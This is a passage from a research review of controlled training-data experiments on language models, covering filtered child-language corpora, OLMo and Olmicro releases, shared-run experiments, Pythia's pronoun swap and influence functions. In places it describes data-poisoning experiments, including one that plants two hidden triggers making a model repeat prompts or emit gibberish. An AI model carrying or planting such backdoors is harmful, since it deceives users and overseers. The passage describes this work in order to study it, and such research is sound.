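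Oddly, the transformers did better on "wanna" when the filters had removed evidence about other constructions. Yang and colleagues suggest that removing many ordinary questions made questions with "wanna" relatively more common. But the filters removed less than 0.3% of all sentences, so this proportion can hardly have changed. The improvement could also be due to seed variation, especially at 10 million words, where the unfiltered models' scores had a standard deviation of 11.4 points. The LSTMs did worse on "wanna" after the same filtering.

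Larger corpora generally helped, but part of the improvement may have come from larger models. The transformers trained on 10 million words have 30 million parameters, and those trained on more text have 111 million. Yang and colleagues chose the best size for each corpus, which is sensible for finding out what a model can learn from a given amount of text. But because model size also changes between 10 and 30 million words, that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of corpus size.

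They also trained models on Wikipedia text with matching word counts. They report that child-oriented text was consistently better for binding, yes/no questions and "wanna". But in their accuracy table, Wikipedia gave higher scores on yes/no questions at every corpus size, for both transformers and LSTMs. The gap for transformers was 8.5 points at 100 million words. The evidence that childlike text is better for learning grammar is therefore mixed.

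In a final experiment, the team gave models built-in preferences that might help children learn language, such as attention that follows sentence structure, a focus on recent words that fades during training, or initial training on an artificial formal language. The first two improved scores on general grammar tests such as BLiMP, but none helped consistently across PoSH-Bench. So a method that raises a BabyLM score may do little to help models learn the constructions in the learnability debate.

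### Leaks, collateral damage and comparisons with children

A filter can miss instances. Misra and Mahowald assumed that they might have missed 300, and their controls showed that so few would not explain their results. But only 18 cases were checked by hand, so the search could plausibly have missed more than a quarter of all instances, or about 900. It is also reassuring that the models learned the invented word orders less well, despite training on more than 2,000 examples of them.

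Yang and colleagues checked 1,000 of the 5,700 remaining sentences containing words like "herself" and found six with direct evidence about binding. This suggests that about 30 such sentences remained among 1.5 million, which they consider negligible. At the rate they report, the filter would have removed about 1,000 sentences from a corpus of that size. But they deliberately made the filter too broad, so many of the removed sentences probably contained no direct evidence. The remaining 30, though few, could therefore be a sizeable share of the original evidence.

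Broad filters also remove sentences useful for learning other things. The yes/no question filter removes complicated sentences in general, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the simpler corpus may have made the rule easier to learn. Replacing the deleted sentences keeps the amount of text constant but does not restore its complexity. A better control would remove equally complex sentences unrelated to the construction. Misra and Mahowald come closer to this with a comparison that removes an equal amount of other text.

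Even a perfect filter would not show how children learn. If a model learns a rule from filtered text, the text contains enough information for that kind of learner, so the rule can be learned from such text without innate grammar. Children might still rely on innate constraints to learn it. If a model fails, the information may be missing from the text, or the model may be unable to use it.

In their retrospective on this research, Bazin and colleagues argue for caution more broadly, noting that nobody has established what a developmentally realistic corpus should contain. The winning model in the 10-million-word track in 2025, for example, trained on no speech addressed to children. CHILDES, the usual source of such speech, also includes a good deal of children's own speech. Models trained on realistic corpora generally score below humans on grammar tests, and realistic text does not consistently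 improve their scores. Bazin and colleagues think this suggests that models and children learn in importantly different ways.

Bazin and colleagues also object to training on the same text up to ten times, because a child hears each sentence once. The organizers of the first two challenges replied that people can revisit remembered language, but Bazin and colleagues find no justification for treating this as equivalent to further training. The objection matters most for claims about efficiency. Repeated passes add no new sentences, so a model that learns a rule after ten passes still shows that the information was in the text, but not that a learner could extract it as quickly as a child does.

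Sentence-pair tests also hold models to a lower standard than people. Leivada and colleagues, cited by Bazin and colleagues, note that people can judge a single sentence without comparing it with a nearly identical one. In the studies that Yang and colleagues use for comparison, children acted out sentences or produced their own. Children aged about four and a half to six formed 80% of yes/no questions correctly, and six-year-olds scored 89% on binding. The best PoSH-Bench transformers trained on the 100-million-word child corpus scored 52% on questions and 73% on binding. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but the gap doesn't support the idea that these models learn as efficiently as children.

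### Restricted text with a larger model

Some failures in these experiments could be due to the small size of the networks rather than the text they were trained on. LittleLearner, a model from August 2026, helps separate the two causes. It has 5 billion parameters but was trained only on what children study in primary school. If it lacks an ability, a shortage of parameters is a less likely explanation than it would be for a network with 30 or 111 million.

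Limiting the subject matter is also useful for questions that a word limit doesn't suit, such as whether a model can work out ideas that its training material never covered. The same filtering problems apply, since one advanced explanation left in the material could account for an apparent discovery. Repeating the experiment also takes more compute. Each training token requires about 45 times as many operations as in the larger PoSH-Bench transformer, which makes it much harder to run extra seeds and separately filtered arms.

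## Several experiments inside one larger run: the OLMo models

Groups that cannot afford a new multi-billion-parameter run for every question can study a run that someone else has already paid for, or fit several experiments into one new run. Both are much easier when a developer has published everything about an existing run, as the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, has done for its OLMo models since 2024.

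### What Ai2 releases

*OLMo* (2024) introduced the first of these models together with their training data, training and evaluation code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs. Pythia had already included most of these. Ai2 also wants its models to perform well, so it changes the recipe with each generation. As a result, comparisons between older and newer OLMo models are not controlled.

OLMo 2 has models with about 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters and a shuffled corpus of 3.9 trillion tokens. The next generation, which Ai2 spells Olmo 3, has models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the 32B base model beat two other fully open models, Stanford's Marin 32B and the Swiss Apertus 70B, and that on mathematics and code it came within a few points of strong models whose training data is undisclosed.

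The Olmo 3 release is complete enough for outsiders to repeat the training. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran et al., 2026) describes how a Google team retrained the 7B model from scratch, using different software and Google's own chips. The team repeated the first two stages and matched the original on both training loss and held-out tests.

On November 30, 2026, Ai2 released a controlled suite in the style of Pythia. *Introducing Olmicro* describes five base models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, trained with the same three-stage recipe. The release includes the data, the code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart. The main training stage for the smallest model takes about a day on eight GPUs. Many university groups could therefore train their own altered versions from scratch.

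Unlike Pythia, Olmicro trains larger models on more text. The main stage uses 423 billion tokens for the smallest model and 5.07 trillion for the largest, or about 1,500 and 1,900 tokens per parameter. As in DataDecide, a comparison between sizes therefore mixes the effects of more parameters and more data. Their combined effect seems regular, since a line fitted to the four smaller models predicted the largest model's average score to within 0.3 points.

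Four fifths of Olmicro's layers are also recurrent, so they carry forward a summary of earlier text instead of looking back at every token. Ai2 had used a similar design in Olmo Hybrid, a 7B model. Future Olmo models may change the architecture again. In *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, Wiggers (2026) describes training software for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and calls this software one of the core systems behind the next generation.

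### What a series of checkpoints can show

Researchers can use checkpoints from a single run to find out when a property appears. For example, *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used OLMo-2-7B to study how well a model's internal states predict activity in the two halves of the human brain. A difference in prediction accuracy between the left and right halves emerged during training, along with the model's grammatical ability.

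That study could date the onset of the asymmetry only to the interval between two checkpoints. It used ten, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 billion to about 4 trillion tokens, so each had trained on about 2.5 times as much text as the one before. Researchers who need finer timing can use more checkpoints. Ai2 has published a separate set from the early training of OLMo-2-1B, when many abilities change fastest.

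The asymmetry and the learning of grammar appear together, but they may have separate causes. It is also possible that learning grammar produces the asymmetry, or that some other change that comes with more training produces both. The study repeated its analysis on two Pythia models to check that the pattern was not specific to OLMo. This makes coincidence less likely but does not show that one development causes the other.

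Nor can checkpoints from one run show what would have happened with different training data. If $Y_s(D)$ is a model's score after $s$ steps on corpus $D$, the effect of changing the corpus to $D'$ is

$$Y_s(D') - Y_s(D).$$

Additional checkpoints give more values of $Y_s(D)$ but none of $Y_s(D')$. To study the effect of data, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) therefore compared two separate runs from the LLM360 project, one trained mainly on code and the other mainly on ordinary language.

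Changes between training stages can be especially misleading. In its second stage, Olmo 3 trains on a new selection of text while the learning rate falls. If a score jumps during this stage, either change could be responsible.

The models that Ai2 derived from Olmo 3 7B offer a better comparison. *Represented but misread* (2026) explains that Ai2 trained three models from the same base: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one with reinforcement learning alone. Any difference between them must have arisen after they split, although they differ in both data and training method.

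Researchers have to train a model again to learn the effect of one specific change to the pretraining data. *Rewriting History* proposes doing this with resumed runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead repeated the early part of a run from its first step and justified the compute by testing many changes at once.

### Ten experiments on OLMo-2-1B

Bordt and Pawelczyk, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, made the following changes in their 210-billion-token run.

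| Experiment | Tokens changed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge acquisition | 26 million | Add texts about invented entities |
| Mathematical reasoning | 180 million | Add synthetic school problems |
| Benchmark contamination | 106 million | Add test questions with their answers |
| Memorization patterns | 246 million | Add conversations, many with marker tokens attached |
| Verbatim memorization | 1.1 billion | Remove 1,000 memorized passages |
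| Watermarks | 210 million | Add random noise to the vectors that represent tokens |
| Poisoning | 235 million | Add examples that teach two hidden triggers |
| Forgetting curves | 19 million | Replace nine whole batches |
| News articles | 152 million | Add articles, some of them repeatedly |
| Random replacement | 1.5 billion | Substitute unused text from the same corpus |

The changes affected 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the training text. About 2.6 billion of these came from parts of OLMo's own corpus that the run would not otherwise have reached, so only about 0.55% of the training text was of a different kind or had been modified artificially.

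To try out sharing a run between teams, another research group designed the random-replacement experiment without knowing the details of the other experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk did not report results for that experiment or the one with news articles, so the evidence that sharing works comes from the other eight experiments.

For a control, Bordt and Pawelczyk took Ai2's OLMo-2-1B checkpoint from step 90,000 and trained it for another 10,000 steps on unaltered data, lowering the learning rate to zero as they did in the treated run. The two models had the same starting weights and, apart from the experimental changes, the same batches in the same order. Because Ai2 had already done the first 90% of the training, the control took only a tenth of the computation of a new run. The finished OLMo-2-1B would have been a poor control because it had trained on 4 trillion tokens. Its checkpoint after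 210 billion tokens would not have worked either, because the learning rate was still high at that point and a model's loss usually drops when the rate falls.

### When experiments can share a run

Suppose a researcher wants to know how inserting test answers affects a model's test scores. In a shared run, the synthetic mathematics problems might also raise those scores, or make the inserted answers easier to memorize. The measured effect would then differ from the effect of inserting the answers alone.

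Let $S$ be the set of experiments included in a run and $Y_i^S$ the resulting outcome for experiment $i$. An ordinary experiment, run by itself, measures

$$\tau_i = Y_i^{\{i\}} - Y_i^{\emptyset},$$

where $\emptyset$ stands for a run with no experiments. A shared run of $n$ experiments, written $[n]$, measures $Y_i^{[n]} - Y_i^{\emptyset}$ instead. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if

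$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \stackrel{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\} \cup T} \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every } T \subseteq [n] \setminus \{i\}.$$

The symbol $\stackrel{d}{=}$ means that the two outcomes have the same probability distribution. An experiment's outcome may vary by chance, but its distribution must not depend on which other experiments share the run. If this holds, the shared run gives a valid estimate of $\tau_i$ for every experiment.

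Ten experiments have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations, and comparing distributions would take several seeds for each. Nobody could check the condition directly at this scale, and doing so would require the separate runs that sharing one is meant to avoid.

### A short test for interference

Bordt and Pawelczyk propose a much cheaper test that researchers can do before the main run:

1. Take an intermediate checkpoint. They used OLMo-2-1B at step 100,000.
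2. Train it for 100 steps, replacing about 1% of the text with data from one experiment.
3. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, including those whose data the model did not receive.
4. Return to the same checkpoint and repeat the process for each of the other experiments.
5. Do it once more with data from all the experiments together, which replaces about 10% of the text.

The results form a table with a row for each experiment's data and a column for each outcome. If the experiments do not interfere, only the diagonal entries, which show each experiment's effect on its own outcome, should be large. Each entry in the last row, for all the experiments together, should match the diagonal entry in its column.

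Scores also fluctuate in ordinary training. To measure this, Bordt and Pawelczyk recorded the outcomes every 100 steps over 2,000 training steps with no intervention. They built their confidence intervals from the gap between the highest and lowest values, so a change had to be larger than that gap to count as significant.

They first tried the method on ten standard benchmarks, where they expected interference. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. Training on all ten benchmarks together raised scores more, on average, than training on each benchmark's answers alone. The test can therefore detect interference when experiments are closely related.

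The paper found no significant interference among the experiments in the shared run. The result was the same with a checkpoint from step 1,000,000 and with the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models. Using a tenth as much experimental data gave a similar result, but the effects were smaller and any interference would have been harder to see.

The test can miss some interference between experiments. Except in the last row, it measures how one experiment's data changes another's outcome when the second experiment is absent, whereas the independence condition concerns what happens when both are present. If the watermarks made the model learn the poisoned examples faster but had no effect on a model without poisoned examples, the entry for watermarks and poisoning would be zero even though the two experiments interfered. The last row might reveal this interference, but it combines all the experiments, so opposite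 influences could cancel out. The last row is also the only test of higher-order interactions, in which three or more experiments produce an effect that no pair would.

The small amount of data is another weakness. One percent of the tokens in 100 steps is about 2 million, whereas the mathematics experiment alone inserted 180 million over the full run. Interference that builds up slowly could be too small to notice after 100 steps.

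Bordt and Pawelczyk also could not use the test for the verbatim-memorization experiment, which removes passages from the whole run. The checkpoint had already trained on those passages many times, so leaving them out for 100 more steps would hardly change what it had memorized. The same problem would arise with any filtered-corpus experiment.

### Do the results match those of separate runs?

As a further check, Bordt and Pawelczyk designed five of the experiments to repeat earlier studies, and all five led to the same conclusions.

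The contamination experiment inserted some benchmark questions into the training data 4 times and others up to 144 times. The model's accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher on questions repeated 4 times than on questions it had not seen, and 19 points higher on those repeated 144 times. Another group of questions appeared only early in the run. By the end of training, the model had lost most of the accuracy it gained from them, but a significant effect remained for questions repeated 144 times.

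The memorization experiment attached secret markers to conversations and tested whether an observer could tell which conversations had been in the training data. Rare tokens made the most revealing markers, as in the earlier work. In the poisoning experiment, one unusual string of characters made the model repeat the user's prompt, and another made it produce gibberish. Without these triggers, the poisoned model behaved much like the control.

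For the forgetting curves, Bordt and Pawelczyk tracked the loss on batches that only the treated model had trained on. The loss reached its lowest point about 25 steps after the model trained on a batch, probably because the optimizer's running averages kept pushing the weights in the same direction. It then rose towards the loss of the model that had never trained on the batch.

The most surprising result is that removing every exact copy of a passage from the training text often didn't stop the model from memorizing it. Bordt and Pawelczyk did this for 1,000 passages that the control could continue word for word for 25 tokens, and the treated model still completed 74.4% of them exactly. Many were software licences and other stock text, so the model could presumably learn them from versions with slightly different wording. Other experiments in the run could have interfered directly with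 this one because they added text from the same corpus, so Bordt and Pawelczyk had to check that none of them put the removed passages back.

These agreements are reassuring, but they are a coarse check for interference. The new run used a different model from the earlier studies, so Bordt and Pawelczyk looked for the same conclusions and did not expect the same numbers. For example, the rate of verbatim completion was higher in the new run than the earlier study's rate of about 40%, which could be due to the model, the choice of passages or interference from other experiments. A replication that accepts such differences can detect only interference strong enough to overturn a conclusion.

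### Adjusting the data during training

The knowledge experiment measured how much text a model needs to learn a fact. Studies of this kind usually insert a fact at a fixed rate and test the model afterwards, but Bordt and Pawelczyk adjusted the rate during training. They wrote questions about four texts describing invented entities, such as a government on Mars, and had another language model paraphrase each text 10,000 times.

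Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability that the model gave to the right answers. The target at step $s$ of a run with $S$ steps was

$$p(s) = 0.08 \times \frac{s}{S}.$$

The program doubled the number of paraphrases in the next stretch of training if the measured probability was more than 5% below the target, and halved the number if the probability was more than 5% above. Bordt and Pawelczyk later limited how much the number could change at once, because the doubling had caused sudden spikes.

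The final probability was 0.05, short of the target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of the factual questions correctly. The paper describes the knowledge as successfully acquired, although the model got most of the questions wrong. The model had clearly learned something, since the control would almost certainly have failed these questions. This took 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million per text. The paraphrases came from a small language model and may have been less informative than natural writing, so this is at best a rough estimate of how many tokens a model needs.

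A design with feedback also makes it harder to guarantee that the experiments are independent. If another experiment had made the model learn the facts more slowly, the program would have inserted more paraphrases, and the final score might still have looked normal. Researchers should therefore test for interference in the number of inserted tokens as well as the final score.

The mathematics experiment had a clearer result. After training on 500,000 synthetic problems, the model solved 51.5% of new five-step problems, compared with 5.8% for the control. The training problems took at most ten steps. On eleven-step problems, the treated model scored 7.2% and the control 4.6%, with 4.3% expected from guessing. The improvement on longer problems was statistically significant but very small.

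Sharing a run also allows direct comparisons between treatments. Bordt and Pawelczyk compared, in the same model, two methods of revealing that a model has trained on a text, and found that adding noise to the token vectors worked better than adding a rare token.

### Effects on the rest of the model

Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that few open training runs include such experiments because developers worry about damaging a model they intend to release. In their run, any damage was too small to detect. The treated model answered 55.15% of 10,000 held-out benchmark questions correctly and the control 55.51%. Each score has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The loss on held-out text was 2.6100 for the treated model and 2.6088 for the control. This difference of 0.0012 is much smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.008 that earlier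 work found between seeds of a 300-million-parameter model.

The benchmark comparison may slightly favor the treated model. The held-out questions appear to come from the same seven benchmarks as the questions Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted into the training text. Their test showed that training on one benchmark can help with another, so the inserted questions may have raised the treated model's score a little and hidden a small decline elsewhere. The loss on held-out text does not have this problem, and it also shows almost no damage.

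All of this applies to small changes to the training data. In a short test, Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 5% of the text, and the loss on ordinary text rose slightly. They advise against sharing a run when an experiment changes a large part of the data, or when two experiments target similar behavior. They did not establish how many small experiments can share a run.

They also trained models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters on the same altered data and found that most effects grew with size. But they trained only one treated model at each size, so they could not measure how the results would vary with a different seed. The confidence intervals for contamination, for example, reflect only variation between benchmark questions. Pythia's pronoun experiment has the same limit.

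Bordt and Pawelczyk have released software, *Pretrain Experiments*, that inserts text at chosen positions in the training data of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models and continues training from a checkpoint. Other groups can use it to run the interference test on their own experiments.

### Experiments built into other suites

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built a whole suite around inserted text. They trained standard and perturbed versions of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 and 500 billion tokens. For the perturbed versions, they added book passages, biographies, conversations and test questions to the training data. These additions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

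Each item appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. Items that appeared zero times serve as a control inside the perturbed model. In studies of memorization, it is often unclear whether a model remembers a sentence because it was repeated often or because it is easy to predict. Random assignment avoids this problem by making easy sentences about equally common in every group.

For the same number of copies, the models memorized an item better when trained on the smaller corpus. Six more 1B models, with the text inserted at different points in training, showed that a model can forget sensitive text if the text does not appear again. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend placing such text early in training, as Lesci and colleagues also recommended after studying Pythia.

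Their suite also includes a more direct check for interference than the 100-step test. They trained three more 1B models from scratch, each with only one group of insertions: the text for studying copyright, the text for studying privacy, or the test questions. Comparing each model with the one that received everything shows whether the other insertions changed that group's results over a full run. This comparison is close to the definition of independence, but it requires an extra run for every group of experiments.

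The largest open run with built-in experiments is *Apertus*, from a group of Swiss universities and a national computing center. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained its two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens from over 1,800 languages. They added passages from Project Gutenberg books to study memorization, and synthetic text to study data poisoning. They trained both models with a variant of the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model is less likely to learn long passages exactly. The models showed no substantial word-for-word recall, even of passages that appeared 128 times.

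The 70B run took about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations by the usual rule, almost 300 times as many as Pythia-12B, so a second run without the inserted text would be extremely expensive. The experiments have to rely on comparisons within the model, for example between passages that appeared often and those that appeared rarely. These comparisons can show how repetition affects recall under the Goldfish objective, but not how much the objective itself reduced recall, because the model was trained with it on every passage.

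## Whether a partial retraining can replace a run from scratch

Retraining only the end of a run shows whether a nearly finished model can still lose or gain a property, but it may not show whether the model would have developed that property if its data had been different from the start.

### The pronoun swap

Biderman and colleagues changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the last 7% of training for the 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile. For the 1.4B model, they also tried making the change over the last 21% of training, or 63 billion tokens.

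Nearly all the gendered pronouns in the altered text were therefore feminine, whereas the random swaps in the MultiBERTs experiment gave roughly equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns.

Biderman and colleagues measured the effect with two tests. In their version of WinoBias, the model receives a sentence about two people with different occupations, such as a mover and a librarian, and picks "him" or "her" to replace one of them. The score is the share of items on which the model gives the stereotyped pronoun the higher probability, so 1 means it always follows the stereotype and 0.5 means no bias. The CrowS-Pairs score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability.

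After training on the altered text, the WinoBias score fell at every model size, and the 6.9B model switched from favoring the stereotyped pronoun to favoring the other one. CrowS-Pairs scores also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started with more bias on that test. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, hardly changed, so the models had not simply become worse at predicting text.

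The explanations for these patterns are less convincing. Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models show less bias on WinoBias because they can learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns, but more bias on CrowS-Pairs because they are better at learning correlations. If greater capacity can explain both results, it doesn't predict whether a larger model will be more or less biased.

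They had doubts about both tests. Neither was designed for models that predict the next token, so they had to adapt them. CrowS-Pairs scores also fluctuated during training, and they did not determine whether the bias was changing or the test was unreliable.

Their version of WinoBias may also fail to distinguish an unbiased model from one that always answers "her". If half the items call for each pronoun, both would score 0.5. Training on almost exclusively feminine pronouns should make a model more likely to answer "her" to anything, so its score could fall towards 0.5 while its associations between occupations and gender stay intact. Separate scores for occupations stereotyped as male and female would settle this. At 6.9B the score fell below 0.5, which is still a bias, but in the opposite direction. This reversal is harder to explain by a preference for "her", because always giving that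 answer would not push the score below 0.5.

### What a late change leaves out

Let $Y(A, B)$ be the score of a model that trains first on text $A$ and then, for the last part of the run, on text $B$. Write $D$ for the original text and $D'$ for the altered text. The effect of altering the whole run is

$$Y(D', D') - Y(D, D) = \big[Y(D, D') - Y(D, D)\big] + \big[Y(D', D') - Y(D, D')\big].$$

A resumed run measures the effect of altering only the text that comes after the checkpoint, and provides no information about the further effect of altering the early text as well.

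The learning rate makes the problem worse. Pythia's falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. Ignoring the short warm-up, its value after a fraction $x$ of training is

$$\eta(x) = \eta_{\max}\,\big[0.1 + 0.45\,(1 + \cos \pi x)\big].$$

The learning rate is 11% of its peak when the 7% branch begins and about a fifth of its peak when the 21% branch begins. The last 7% of training contributes 1.3% of the learning rate summed over all steps, and the last 21% contributes 5%. Since the size of Adam's updates roughly follows the learning rate, the altered text could move the weights much less than its share of the tokens suggests. But no later training could overwrite its effect.

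If changing the data late in training has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the data is unimportant, because the model may no longer have been able to change much. Finding an effect is more informative. The pronoun swap shows that pronouns in the last part of training can affect these two scores, but it does not show that earlier pronouns caused the original bias.

A late change does not always produce a weaker version of the full effect. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found that the same intervention had different effects depending on when it began. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and added safety data from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, examples of refusals, and special tokens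 marking harmful text. Until the safety data was added, the models trained on text without harmful material.

With ordinary sampling, the base models that began the intervention after 20% or 60% of training were safer than the one that began it at the start. But with a decoding method that uses the special tokens to avoid harmful continuations, beginning at the start worked best. Earlier interventions also made it easier to distinguish safe from harmful text using the models' internal states. A researcher who tested only a late start would have overestimated the benefit of a full intervention under ordinary sampling and underestimated it under the other decoding method.

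Starting earlier also meant using more safety data, so timing and quantity changed together. The error bars seem to reflect repeated sampling of answers, not repeated training runs. The experiment is still good reason not to assume that a late intervention has the same effect as an early one, only smaller.

Increasing the share of specialized data does not necessarily help. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) varied when specialized data entered training (12 to 105 billion tokens into the run) and its share of the mixture (10 to 80%). Results got worse as the data was introduced later, at 42, 63 and then 84 billion tokens, even though its share rose from 10 to 20 to 30%. For code, a high share gave the largest gains when introduced early but did harm when introduced late.

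The most direct test would be to train several 70-million-parameter models, each with a different seed, with the pronoun swap in place from the first step, and compare them with the branch that introduces the swap late in training. Full runs at this size take little compute, but the answer might differ for larger models.

A resumed run is an adequate substitute when the question is about the later data itself, such as whether a developer can still reduce a bias near the end of training. *Rewriting History* takes this approach, altering documents in the stretch of training just before a checkpoint and repeating that stretch. In case studies of factual knowledge and gender bias, the altered documents did not fully explain the models' behavior. The rest of the behavior could come from relevant documents that the search missed or from text earlier in training, and repeating one stretch cannot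 distinguish between these explanations.

### Changing one row of one batch

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, made a much smaller change and followed it for almost an entire run. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens each, with one twin run and three treated runs for each of eight seeds. The four runs for each seed had identical weights until step 200 of 9,536, which Speck and Shepard confirmed by comparing fingerprints of the weights on two machines.

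At step 200, when the learning rate reached its peak, the researchers replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch. The new row contained a 194-token passage surrounded by other text. In one treated run the passage was prose about a real person who appears four times in the corpus, in another it was similar prose about an invented person, and in the third it was random characters. Training after that step was deterministic and used the same data in the same order across runs.

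To test whether a model had learned a prose passage, the researchers compared its loss on that passage with the loss of the run trained on the other prose passage. The table shows how much lower the loss was for the model trained on the passage, and the smallest difference the final comparison had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Passage | 50 steps later | End of training | Detectable at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
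| Invented person | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Real person | 0.044 | −0.009 | 0.079 |

After 50 steps, the models gave each token of the passage they had trained on about 4% more probability, and the effect appeared with all eight seeds. By the end, the difference was not statistically significant for either passage. The evidence that the learning faded is much stronger for the passage about the invented person, where an effect of the original size would probably have been detected. For the real person, the final comparison was too imprecise to rule out even an effect that large. Both results come from an analysis that Speck and Shepard added after finding nothing in their planned comparisons.

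When to measure therefore depends on the question. A test soon after a single exposure shows whether the model can learn from it, while a test at the end of training shows whether the exposure affects the finished model. Several measurements during training can distinguish text that the model never learned from text that it learned and forgot. The pronoun swap continued until the last step, so its results describe the effect while it was fresh. The same is true of the 100-step interference test on OLMo 2.

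The experiment also shows a limit of twin runs. At the end of training, the distance between the weights of a treated model and its twin was 44% of the distance between models with different seeds. This was true whether the new row contained prose or random characters, so the distance depended more on whether something had changed than on what had changed. The models behaved much more alike than this distance suggests. When Speck and Shepard averaged the weights of a treated model and its twin in varying proportions, the loss rose only 3% as much as it did for two models with different seeds.

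Even a precise measurement of behavior can mislead if the twin is the only control. At the end of the runs, one group of treated models differed from its twins by a statistically significant 0.052 in loss on a passage it had never trained on. Speck and Shepard attribute this to drift shared by all the treated runs. Comparing two treated arms removed it. Researchers who resume a run would therefore benefit from a second treated arm with an irrelevant change of similar size.

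Late branches show less of this drift because they have less time to separate. In the GPT-2 runs with the invented person, the distance from the twin was 1.4 after 50 steps, 220 halfway through training and 237 at the end. A run resumed late in training can therefore give a more precise answer than a run from scratch, though the question it answers is narrower.

### Influence estimates

Removing each training example in turn and retraining would take a run for every example. Influence functions avoid this by estimating the effect from the finished model. For a training set of $N$ examples, removing example $z$ should change the loss on a test item $q$ by about

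$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

Here $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example $z$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Together they give an estimate of how far the weights would move without $z$, and the gradient for $q$ converts that movement into a change in loss. For a language model, $H$ is too large to invert exactly, so researchers use approximations.

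The formula works well when the loss has a single minimum and training has reached it, as in regularized logistic regression. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. Bae, Ng and colleagues compared the estimates with actual retraining in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). The table gives the correlations they found for five networks trained to recognize handwritten digits.

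| Network | Retraining from the original starting weights | Retraining from the trained weights | Constrained adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

They deleted only 20 examples per network, so correlations between about −0.44 and 0.44 are consistent with no relationship. Even so, the estimates clearly did not predict the results of retraining well, whether retraining began from the original starting weights or the trained ones.

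The last column covers a different counterfactual, in which the trained model is adjusted to predict one example less well, with a penalty on changes to its other predictions and its weights. Influence estimates predicted the result of this adjustment very well. Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimates are accurate, but for a different question from the one researchers usually have in mind. The adjustment can help find mislabelled or unusually important examples, but it does not show what a new model would learn without them.

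Few researchers have checked such estimates against retraining in large language models. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) explain in *DATE-LM* that even approximate versions of the check take hundreds of retrained models. They instead tested attribution methods, which estimate the influence of training examples, on practical tasks such as finding toxic training data. No method was best on every task, and simpler techniques sometimes matched or outperformed the attribution methods.

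Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found a way to check influence estimates against retraining with less compute. They trained GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others on the same corpus without the sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For test items that only the model trained on the full corpus got right, they checked whether influence estimates ranked the removed sentences highly.

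On average, the removed sentences usually received higher scores than the rest, but results for individual test items varied much more. With the best method, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern for phrases such as "there are few cars", but only 30% did for words like "himself". Many of the top-ranked sentences without the pattern were still relevant. For instance, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But for words like "himself", a standard keyword search found sentences with the right pattern every time.

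For facts, the figure was at most 35%, but the check was less reliable. Of the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia supported well enough to test, the filtered model got 261 wrong that the full model got right. Its accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, so it must also have got about 160 right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing a name from the corpus can make the model less likely to give that name as a wrong answer to other questions. Chance may also have contributed, since they used one seed and the two models trained on their data in different orders. Some of the 261 new errors may therefore have had little to do with the removed sentences.

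Repetition makes attribution harder still. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. TRAK, a leading attribution method, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50. The share found by EK-FAC, another leading method, fell from 70% to 45%.

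Part of the problem comes from the loss. If a model gives a token probability $p$, the usual gradient is $(1-p)$ times the gradient of the negative log-odds, $-\ln[p/(1-p)]$. Tokens that the model predicts confidently therefore contribute almost nothing, even if they state the fact in question. Using the log-odds instead, and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, increased the share of the right documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. But finding the documents that state a fact does not show what removing one would do. If 50 documents teach the same fact, deleting any one may change nothing.

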